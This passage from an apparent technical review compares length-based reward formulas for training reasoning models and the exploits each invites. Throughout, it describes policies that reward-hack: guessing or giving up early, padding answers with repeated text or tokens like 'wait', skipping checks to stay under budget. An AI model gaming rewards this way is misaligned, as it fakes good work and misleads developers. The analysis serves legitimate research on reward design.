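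However, these experiments used the PRM only to guide a search through possible solutions and did not train the policy. The adjustment was also small, lowering the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average. In one of the paper's examples, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5. A reduction of 0.04 would lower that score to about 0.93.

In reinforcement learning, the policy would also adapt to the adjusted scores. Song and colleagues identify the suspect features from the PRM's mistakes on text from fixed policies. A policy in training could move to other features that the PRM overrates, so the developer would have to repeat the search as the policy changed.

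## Length rewards and penalties: the formulas and what each pays for

A program can count an answer's tokens exactly, so a policy can't exploit errors in the count as it can exploit errors in a PRM's scores. But the policy can still earn a length reward without reasoning better, either by stopping before it has solved the problem or by padding its answer. Whether stopping early or padding earns more reward depends mainly on how the formula treats wrong answers.

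### One form for most designs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write most length rewards in one form. For an answer y to a question x,

$$R(x,y) = C(y) + \lambda(y)\,S(y)$$

C is normally the outcome reward, and S depends on the answer's length. λ controls which answers the length term applies to and how strongly. Unless stated otherwise, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0. L is the answer's length in tokens.

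The simplest length term is a linear cost on every answer, −αL, where α is the price of a token.

For Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the length term depends on the other answers in the group. If the shortest has length $L_{\min}$ and the longest $L_{\max}$, a correct answer gets

$$S = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

The length reward for a correct answer runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets the same value if that value is negative and zero otherwise, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. Moonshot left the penalty off at the start of training because it could slow early learning, then applied it at constant strength.

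A related design by Arora and Zanette compares lengths only among correct answers. It subtracts α·σ(z) from a correct answer's reward, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeds the mean, and σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1.

With a hard cut-off, any answer that exceeds the limit counts as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a gradual penalty as the answer approaches the limit. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops.

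Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length n in the prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." They trained two versions:

$$R_{\text{exact}} = C - \alpha\,|n - L|, \qquad R_{\text{max}} = C \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

L1-Exact reduces the reward when an answer misses the target length in either direction. L1-Max treats the target as a budget and multiplies the reward for correctness by a length term clipped between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses exactly the budget receives 0.5, and a wrong answer receives 0 at any length.

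Liu and colleagues' method, LASER, adds 0.5 to the reward for a correct answer that is no longer than a target length. The length of a wrong answer does not affect its reward.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a soft length penalty like DAPO's and reduces it for correct answers to hard questions. If a share s of the group's answers is correct, the penalty on each correct answer is multiplied by s, while wrong answers receive the full penalty.

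### The same four answers under each formula

The table shows each answer's advantage in a group with correct answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and wrong answers of 500 and 6,000 tokens. All advantages use GRPO's normalisation, although not all of these developers used GRPO. The hard cut-off is at 3,000 tokens. Both soft penalties start at 3,000 tokens and reach 1 at 5,000, because DAPO's real settings would not penalise these answers. The target is 4,000 tokens for L1 and 2,000 for LASER.

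| Formula | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 500 | Wrong, 6,000 | Cheapest exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | None through length |
| Linear cost, 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | 1.18 | 0.67 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Guess early |
| Linear cost, 0.3 per 1,000 tokens | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −1.59 | Give up at once |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.30 | 0.57 | −0.60 | −1.27 | Give up sooner than the rest of the group |
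| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.89 | −1.00 | −1.00 | Skip checks on easy questions |
| Hard cut-off | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | Guess before the limit |
| Soft cost | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 | Give up before the cost begins |
| Soft cost, eased on hard questions | 1.04 | 0.72 | −0.24 | −1.53 | Give up before the cost begins |
| L1-Exact | 0.31 | 1.47 | −1.18 | −0.60 | Pad up to the target |
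| L1-Max | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 | Skip checks to stay within budget |
| LASER | 1.35 | 0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 | Guess when the odds are good |

The short correct answer gains most under every length penalty except L1-Exact. The change for the short wrong answer is more worrying. Its advantage rises from −1.00 with the outcome reward alone to −0.17 with the soft cost, even though the soft cost doesn't apply to it. This happens because the long wrong answer's very low reward pulls down the group's mean, leaving the short wrong answer only slightly below it.

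The steeper linear penalty gives the short wrong answer a positive advantage, larger than that of the 4,000-token correct answer. This penalty subtracts 0.9 from the reward for 3,000 extra tokens, so those tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 90 percentage points. Under the smaller penalty, the threshold is 30 percentage points.

Kimi k1.5's formula avoids this inversion. With a weight of 1 on the length term, a correct answer always earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0. But the policy must either continue or stop before the outcome is known. If the longest answer in the group has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q), or q − 0.5. Giving up quickly earns 0, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. The pressure does not ease as answers get shorter, because the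 longest answer in the group always gets the full penalty. If the lengths run from 1,000 to 1,020 tokens, a correct answer of 1,020 tokens still earns a full point less than a correct answer of 1,000.

### Cut-offs and soft costs

A cut-off gives the 4,000-token correct answer the same advantage as the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The limit cut off more than 45% of its training answers at first, and still more than 10% after 200 steps. All of these answers counted as wrong, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point.

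*DAPO* describes this as noise in the reward. One remedy is to leave cut-off answers out of the update. In a series of cumulative changes to GRPO, this step raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and adding the soft penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The order of the changes may affect how much each appears to contribute. Leaving out cut-off answers also creates an exploit, because a policy can avoid a negative advantage by never finishing an answer that would be wrong. The soft penalty reduces the incentive to do this.

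DAPO also discards every group in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, so length differences are never the only source of advantage. It scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which makes the length penalty smaller relative to the difference between right and wrong. For an answer that would end halfway through the penalty interval, continuing has a higher expected reward than giving up early if the chance of success is above 25%. If wrong answers scored 0, the threshold would be 50%.

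Pardinas and colleagues score wrong answers 0, so their easing rule has more to correct. If the group's solve rate equals the answer's chance of success, the rule lowers the same threshold from 50% to about 38%. It helps less on the hardest questions, because when every answer in a group fails, none gets the reduced penalty and all the long answers get the full one. DAPO would discard that group. Pardinas and colleagues say their filter removes groups with zero advantage, and a failed group whose answers have different length penalties would pass such a filter.

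They compared the eased penalty with the fixed one on a 15-billion-parameter model, using the same data and training algorithm. On AIME 2025, the model scored 73.3% before training, 71.7% with the fixed penalty and 78.3% with the eased penalty. Average length fell from 16,600 tokens to 11,100 with the fixed penalty and 11,300 with the eased one. The eased penalty also did better on the other three benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. This is fairly good evidence for easing the penalty, although AIME has only 30 questions and the results average just two training runs.

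The length penalty probably doesn't directly explain most of the shortening. It begins at 14,000 tokens, yet with the eased penalty, average length on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 3,500 tokens to 1,900. Either training the model to shorten long answers also made its short answers shorter, or something else in the training did.

### Targets and bonuses

L1-Exact reverses the ranking of the two correct answers in the table. With a target of 4,000 tokens and Aggarwal and Welleck's α of 0.0003, the 1,000-token answer loses 0.9 points for being too short. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens away from the target gets a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to pad its answer when a user requests more reasoning than a question needs. Aggarwal and Welleck note that L1-Exact may use extra tokens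 on simpler problems, and found that L1-Max reduces this waste.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on length targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens missed them by about 3% on average on mathematics problems and by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length targets. Another 120 training steps with the L1-Max reward closed this gap, with the model often using as few as half the tokens.

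The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the South Korean company Naver, describes the same sequence with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. The model trained for about 300 steps with L1-Exact and then about 100 with L1-Max. Liu and colleagues had more trouble at that scale. Their L1-Max reward rose steadily with a 4,096-token window but fluctuated a lot with a 16,384-token one. They suggest that the training targets were spread too thinly over the wider range.

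LASER doesn't reward short wrong answers, but quick guesses can still earn more on average than careful answers. Liu and colleagues score a wrong answer −0.5. A correct answer scores 1.5 if it stays within the target length and 1 if it exceeds it. Quick guesses that stay within the target and are right 60% of the time average 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70, while careful answers that exceed the target and are right 75% of the time average 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625.

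A target that suits each question reduces this problem because careful work then fits within it. LASER-D, a variant of LASER, sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how many of the policy's answers are correct. About every 20 steps, it tests the policy on a small set of problems and gives each level the shortest target within which the expected number of correct answers is at least one. With eight answers per question, the calculation assumes six correct answers for an easy question and one for a hard question, so the easy target needs to cover only a sixth of the answers, while the hard target has to cover all of them.

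In training, the targets for hard questions stayed close to the maximum length, while those for medium questions fell from over 10,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The rule could also create a feedback loop on easy questions, in which shorter answers lower the target and the lower target rewards still shorter answers. The developer has to set a minimum target to stop this.

### Why wrong answers are the hard case

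Suppose the policy is stuck on a problem. If it stops now, its answer will certainly be wrong. If it continues for another few thousand tokens, it has a 20% chance of success. The value of continuing depends on who pays for the extra tokens:

| Length term | Expected reward for stopping | Expected reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 |
| Continuing costs 0.3, right or wrong | 0 | −0.10 |
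| Continuing costs 0.3, but only if the answer is right | 0 | 0.14 |
| A wrong answer earns 0.3 for the extra length | 0 | 0.44 |

Penalising long wrong answers trains the policy to give up on problems it could sometimes solve. Rewarding long wrong answers, or penalising short ones, keeps the policy working, but the policy would still gain 0.3 in reward by continuing when it had no chance of success, and meaningless text would then be rewarded as much as reasoning. A formula based only on length and correctness can't distinguish a serious failed attempt from rambling, because both can be the same length.

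L1-Max, LASER and Arora and Zanette's design all follow the third row, which exempts wrong answers from the length penalty. This puts no direct pressure on the longest answers, because much of the excess length is in wrong ones. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports answer lengths for a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On AIME 2024, its correct answers averaged 7,634 tokens and its wrong ones 19,420. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the averages were 3,295 and 14,442. Some of the difference must come from difficulty, since hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

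Training may lengthen wrong answers. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) point out that a negative advantage makes the marker that ends the answer less likely, along with other tokens, so the policy becomes less likely to stop at that point. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The answers grew longer, although every answer earned −0.5 regardless of length.

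They attribute the growth to PPO's loss, which is averaged over tokens and so shrinks as a failed answer gets longer. Their plot shows loss falling as length rises, but this is weak evidence of the cause, because averaging over more tokens would produce that pattern whatever made the answers longer. The growth itself is more informative, since nothing in the reward favoured length. However, four problems and one small model are a narrow basis for a general rule.

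### Policies that padded their answers

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, had the opposite worry, that length would grow uncontrollably. They first trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length term. The answers grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell.

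To stabilise the length, they designed a "cosine reward". For an answer of length L and a maximum of $L_{\max}$,

$$R = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward at the maximum. For correct answers the reward falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, which encourages brevity. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, which encourages the policy to keep trying when it is likely to fail. An answer that reaches the limit gets −10.

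The policy has a strong incentive to pad. A very short answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of 2p − 10(1 − p). The same answer padded to just below the limit receives an average of p. Padding therefore gives a higher average reward whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91%.

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler length reward, which adds $L/L_{\max}$ to every answer's reward, with correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the four answers from the worked group get these advantages:

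| Reward | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 500 | Wrong, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.83 | 0.73 | −1.66 | 0.11 |
| Linear reward for length | 0.77 | 1.15 | −1.31 | −0.61 |

Under the cosine reward, the long wrong answer gets a positive advantage because the short wrong one scores so low. Yeo and colleagues used PPO, so their advantages would differ. The linear reward is higher for the longer answer in each pair, so padding increases the reward on every question, including the easy ones.

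The cosine reward stabilised length and accuracy at first, but with enough training the 8-billion-parameter policy began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure to pad was greatest when training accuracy was low, as the formula would suggest, because more answers were wrong and could gain from padding.

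To fix this, they subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each token in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the answer. Before discounting, 200 repeated tokens lower the reward by 10 points, as much as padding can raise it for a wrong answer. The penalty made answers shorter and improved accuracy on the test benchmarks. It worked best when the algorithm confined its effect to tokens near the repeated text. Accuracy on MATH-500 was then about 58%, compared with 55.7% when the penalty carried back to the start of the answer at full strength. The penalty applies only to exact repetition, so a policy could in principle avoid it by rewording the filler.

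Chen and colleagues' linear reward lengthened answers more than any other method they tried, but accuracy fell. A smaller share of answers finished within the length limit, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy. The reward is highest just below the limit, so a policy trained toward that length will sometimes exceed the limit and be cut off before giving its final answer.

A reward for words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait", "verify" and "however", capped at 20 occurrences, worked better. Answers grew longer without the same loss of accuracy. The cap limits how much the policy can gain by scattering these words through its text, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

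Rewarding long wrong answers has not always led to visible padding. LASER-DE, another variant from Liu and colleagues, penalises wrong answers less if they exceed the target length. At matching settings, its average answer length stayed within about 100 tokens of LASER-D's.

### Policies that cut too much

Liu and colleagues also measured hacking in the other direction when they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers. Early in training, the total reward rose while accuracy on the training questions fell, because the reward gained from shorter correct answers outweighed the reward lost from getting fewer answers right.

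Accuracy fell most on easier questions. The model scored 83.9% on MATH-500 before this training and between 74.4% and 78.1% afterwards, depending on the penalty's weight. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed within about 4 points of the original. Short answers alone don't explain the loss on MATH-500. With L1-Max and a budget of 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 79.7% with an average of 875 tokens, fewer than in any run with the group-based penalty.

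These figures show that exempting wrong answers doesn't prevent hacking, because the policy can still shorten its correct answers at a higher risk of error. They don't show whether the policy was guessing, skipping checks or abandoning problems, so a developer would have to read the answers to find out.

A penalty that covers only part of the response would allow another exploit. If a developer counted only the tokens between the reasoning tags, the policy could move its reasoning into the final answer, where extra tokens are not penalized. The formulas above count the whole response, so moving the reasoning wouldn't reduce the penalty.

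The penalty's weight had surprisingly little effect in Liu and colleagues' runs:

| Weight, α | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.6 | 1,069 |
| 0.2 | 78.1 | 1,135 |
| 0.1 | 77.0 | 1,228 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 1,193 |

Reducing the weight eightfold lengthened the answers by only about 12%, and the smallest weight gave the lowest accuracy. Group normalisation is a likely reason for the small change in length, because the weight cancels out whenever every answer in a group is correct, which often happens on easy questions.

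## Why runs with length penalties collapse into short answers

During a run with a length penalty, answers can get shorter for hundreds of steps with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy can then fall by 20 points or more as the answers shrink to a few hundred tokens. Some researchers blame the form of the penalty, especially any penalty on the length of wrong answers. Others blame the way GRPO turns rewards into updates, and argue that even a crude penalty works well with a better optimiser. Which explanation is right determines whether a developer should rewrite the reward or the training algorithm.

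### A length term on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case against the penalty's form in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. In their main comparison, correct answers earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and wrong answers had a length term with weight β of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with average tokens in brackets. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

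| Step | β = 0, run A | β = 0, run B | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2 (5,142) | 87.8 (4,753) | 89.2 (4,666) | 88.0 (4,793) | 88.2 (5,111) |
| 600 | 88.0 (3,937) | 80.6 (1,634) | 76.0 (1,598) | 83.8 (1,823) | 87.6 (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 62.8 (832) | 82.8 (1,812) |
| 1,000 | 87.8 (2,571) | 55.8 (984) | 62.4 (881) | 56.0 (594) | 67.8 (1,392) |
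| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 61.8 (991) | 66.2 (1,453) |

Every run with a length term on wrong answers collapsed. Even when the term's weight, β, was 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on the brevity bonus, accuracy fell from 89.2% at step 200 to 65.4% at step 800. Lee and colleagues conclude that including the term causes the collapse, whatever its weight.

The runs without the term make this much less convincing. Runs A and B differed only in random seed, and run B collapsed at about the same time as the run with β = 0.01. Each of the other weights seems to have had only one run. If any run with the brevity bonus has a 50% chance of collapsing, all three would collapse one time in eight.

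Run A, which the paper counts as stable, had also lost accuracy by step 1,200, falling from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench. Three runs that the paper counts as collapsed scored only slightly lower on OlympiadBench, between 30.1% and 32.5%.

### The argument from group normalisation

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapses to how GRPO treats wrong answers in two kinds of group. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the length penalty lowers the advantage of a long wrong answer only slightly, but they argue that this small push towards brevity accumulates over many updates. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the length penalty distinguishes the answers. As their lengths converge, the standard deviation of their rewards approaches zero, and they claim that the advantages then grow without limit.

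The advantages don't actually diverge. Take two wrong answers whose lengths differ by d tokens, with a charge of β per token. Each reward is βd/2 away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also βd/2, so the advantages are

$$\pm\frac{\beta d/2}{\beta d/2} = \pm 1$$

for any β and any d above zero. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The real trouble is that a one-token difference counts as fully as a difference of 4,000 tokens.

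All-wrong groups are also rare for a model this capable. If the policy solves a question 70% of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong in about one in 230 million groups. Even at a 20% solve rate, only 2.8% of groups will be all wrong. All-correct groups must be far more common, since the untrained model solves 98% of the easiest MATH-500 problems. In those groups, the brevity bonus supplies the entire advantage. Lee and colleagues use this effect to explain the collapse of run B, but every run in the table had the bonus, so it could explain the other three collapses just as well.

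### Which wrong answers lose reward?

The paper's formulas raise a more basic doubt. They give the reward for a wrong answer of ℓ tokens as

$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where L is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. With β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 8,000 tokens loses only 0.002. This punishes short wrong answers, whereas the argument from group normalisation assumes a reward of −βℓ, which punishes long ones.

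If the code follows the printed formula, the term should have worked against the collapse. The timing fits that reading, because accuracy broke down later at larger weights. It had clearly broken down by step 600 at β = 0.01, step 800 at β = 0.05 and step 1,000 at β = 0.10. If the code penalizes length instead, the run with the heaviest penalty collapsed last, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and colleagues attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training, and they may be right, since there was only one run per weight.

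They also tested three other rewards whose runs collapsed, but only one clearly penalizes longer wrong answers more. It subtracts 0.3ℓ/L from every answer's reward, and its run ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. The other two are published rewards. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and ReCut gives a wrong answer −1/ℓ, so longer wrong answers are penalized less.

The paper nevertheless counts all three among the penalties on wrong answers, for which it reports eight collapses out of eight. For rewards that exempt wrong answers or use a simple threshold, it reports one out of six. These counts add up to 14, although the paper describes 11 configurations. Judging by the printed formulas, the collapsed runs all rewarded brevity in correct answers.

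### ACOER

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives wrong answers no length term and adjusts the brevity bonus during training. A correct answer earns

$$1 + \alpha_t\, g\!\left(\frac{\ell}{B_t}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{\log\big(1 + 5(1-x)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the running average reasoning length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. Because the budget shrinks along with the answers, the bonus doesn't keep growing as it would with a fixed maximum length. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more.

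At step 1,200, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. Some of that reduction might have happened without a length reward, since a run that rewarded only correctness used 26% fewer tokens by step 1,000. The reason may be that training with a short maximum length by itself makes a model tend toward shorter answers, as *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) suggests.

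ACOER's accuracy on the hardest of the five MATH-500 levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a difference of about five problems. On a larger set of 1,324 hard problems, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%, so the drop may well be noise.

The reason ACOER worked is less clear. Lowering $\alpha_t$ is meant to reduce the pressure to shorten answers when accuracy drops, but the weight cancels out in an all-correct group, so the control has little effect where the pressure is greatest. The logarithm in g is also undefined once an answer is 20% over budget, which is only 2% longer than the average correct answer, so the code must limit g somehow. If it gives all over-budget answers the same bonus, differences in length between them would stop mattering, which could be what prevents collapse. The evidence is also limited, since ACOER appears to have been run only once and a fixed brevity bonus avoided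 collapse in one of two runs.

### Keeping the cut-off and changing the optimiser

In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA used a crude length penalty, giving no reward to answers longer than 4,000 tokens, and looked for faults in the optimiser instead. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it further on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 answers per problem. Under ordinary GRPO, the answers got shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. The team traced the drop in accuracy to three causes and added a fix for each in turn.

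A cut-off on length can add noise to the reward, and so to the advantages. To measure this noise, *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined answers in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was still reasoning after 8,192 tokens. On average over four test sets, 23.2% of these answers had already stated the correct result.

DLER replaces the group's standard deviation with one calculated over the whole batch of 512 questions. Suppose only one of 16 answers is correct and within the limit. Its reward is 15/16 above the group's mean. Dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.25 gives an advantage of 3.75, while dividing by a batch standard deviation of 0.5 gives 1.88. Under a cut-off, a lone success is likely to be unusually short and may be a lucky guess, so GRPO gives its largest advantages to some of the least reliable answers.

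With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points above GRPO's at roughly the same length. The paper's theoretical argument for the change is weaker. Its proof that a larger spread in rewards makes the advantages more biased assumes that the average of one over the standard deviation rises with the spread, but it falls.

The paper also reports that the variance rises from 0.29 with a 16,000-token cut-off to 0.4 with a 4,000-token cut-off. Rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance much above 0.25, so these figures must measure something else, perhaps standard deviations.

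A separate experiment in *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) supports the change. It compared the two kinds of normalisation under a cut-off with all other settings equal, and the largest advantages were 3.75 and 1.88, as in the example. Near step 280, the accuracy of the run with group normalisation on a set of AMC competition problems dropped sharply to below 5%, while the other run stayed above 10%. Both figures are oddly low given that the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.1% on AMC 2023, so the comparison is better evidence of instability than of the size of the gain.

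**Loss of variety.** GRPO's clipping rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, within one round of updates. A token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but one with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2%. The DLER paper found that the rule affected about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Without these tokens in the updates, the policy settled on a narrow range of answers. With the upper limit raised to 28%, the entropy of the policy's token choices fell at first and then recovered.

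Early in training, all 16 answers earned zero on about half of the questions, mostly because they ran past the cut-off. Later, all 16 earned 1 on nearly 40% of the questions. The team discarded these tied groups and sampled more questions until the batch was full, as *DAPO* does. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again to use more of the available length.

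The team argues that easy questions dominate the batch and make the policy's answers too short. The reward can't cause this directly, because when all the answers in a group tie, each has an advantage of zero. But tied groups leave fewer useful examples in each batch and reduce the standard deviation of its centred rewards. If half the groups tie, that standard deviation falls by about 30%, which makes the advantages in the remaining groups about 40% larger. Discarding tied groups removes both effects.

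### How well the new optimiser worked

With all three changes, DLER shortened answers substantially and recovered the lost accuracy:

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 29.8 | 10,499 |
| 1.5B with DLER | 34.4 | 2,466 |
| 7B, before training | 55.4 | 7,747 |
| 7B with DLER | 55.6 | 2,405 |

The reduction is 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. Both models also matched or beat their original accuracy on the other four benchmarks. This is strong evidence that a plain cut-off doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The results don't show which change mattered most, because the team added them one after another.

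The team then trained with three other length rewards, L1-Max, LASER and a cosine reward, using the same optimiser. None gave a better combination of accuracy and length than the plain cut-off, though each balanced the two differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters more than the penalty.

A well-designed reward can also avoid the accuracy loss. A published 7B model trained with LASER-DE, without DLER's recipe, matched the original model's average accuracy with 59% fewer tokens. DLER's recipe didn't always restore accuracy either. On a stronger 8B model from NVIDIA, AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% as answers got 55% shorter. The team attributed the drop to the public training data. They recovered the lost accuracy by taking only the largest weight changes from training, scaling them down, and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% with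 46% fewer tokens.

### Comparing correct answers only with each other

Other researchers keep a continuous length penalty but change how it enters the advantage. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty lowers the advantage of a long correct answer from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages a correct solution. It proposes weighting correct answers by length only relative to each other, which keeps the learning signal positive for all of them.

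Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace the problem to the baseline. Suppose n of G answers are correct, with an average length $\bar{L}$. A correct answer of length ℓ earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0. Before any division by the standard deviation, the correct answer's advantage is

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{L}\right)$$

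If 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, the penalty compares each correct answer with a baseline of 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of average length is therefore penalized for 3,000 extra tokens. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline.

The algebra is right, but it's unclear whether dilution does much harm. It lowers the reward for every correct answer by the same amount, so the gap between short and long correct answers stays the same. If all the correct answers are the same length, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect, because rewards of 0.7 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

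The DDCA method calculates separate advantages for accuracy and length. It compares the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers, then multiplies the length advantage by the share of answers that are correct. The pressure on length is therefore weak for hard questions. DDCA still divides differences in length by their standard deviation, so a small gap can count as much as a large one. But it doesn't rescale the combined advantage afterwards, so the penalty's weight no longer cancels out when every answer in a group is correct.

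They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2 | 1,683 | 21.9 | 12,158 |
| GRPO with a linear length penalty | 76.1 | 421 | 23.3 | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0 | 1,211 | 26.5 | 9,616 |

The linear penalty shortened answers too much on easy questions, such as those in GSM8K. By the paper's formula, it penalizes only correct answers, so this over-shortening can happen without a penalty on wrong ones. It is what one would expect if most of the pressure towards brevity comes from groups in which every answer is correct.

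An ablation of DDCA suggests that scaling by difficulty matters more for accuracy than separating the baseline. Without the scaling, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 21.9%. Without the separate baseline, it was 25.4%, and answers were longer on both AIME and MATH-500. The longer answers are unexpected if dilution makes the penalty too harsh, as the derivation claims. In discussing the ablation, Peng and colleagues instead say that dilution weakens the pressure to shorten answers.

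### Training only on accepted answers

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplify the optimiser much further by dropping the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the mean. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and 0 otherwise. Because the mean is not subtracted, answers with a reward of 0 have no effect on the update, so training amounts to imitating the policy's own rewarded answers, with a fresh set sampled at every step.

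The simpler method worked about as well as DLER's more complex recipe. The 1.5B model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, while its answers shortened from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%, with 70% fewer tokens. ThinkPrune, which combines a similar cut-off reward with GRPO, had lower accuracy and longer answers at both sizes. At 7B, it scored 69.7% with 4,188 tokens, compared with 2,454 tokens for the simpler method. This supports the view that the optimiser causes much of the damage.

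When Zhao and colleagues divided each answer's contribution by its own length, as the original GRPO does, accuracy and length fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps. Under that rule, each token in an accepted 500-token answer is weighted seven times as heavily as a token in an accepted 3,500-token answer. Dividing instead by the length of the longest answer in the batch kept training stable. Sampling answers at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, also led to answers that were too short and sometimes to collapse.

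This collapse occurred without group normalisation or a penalty on long wrong answers, so neither is necessary for collapse. It is also evidence against Lee and colleagues' claim that threshold penalties are immune because the reward is flat on either side of the threshold. Policy training uses the rewards of the sampled answers, not the slope of the reward, and the rule for averaging over tokens can favour short answers even when those rewards are equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO, so a length penalty isn't necessary either.

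### Testing the two explanations together

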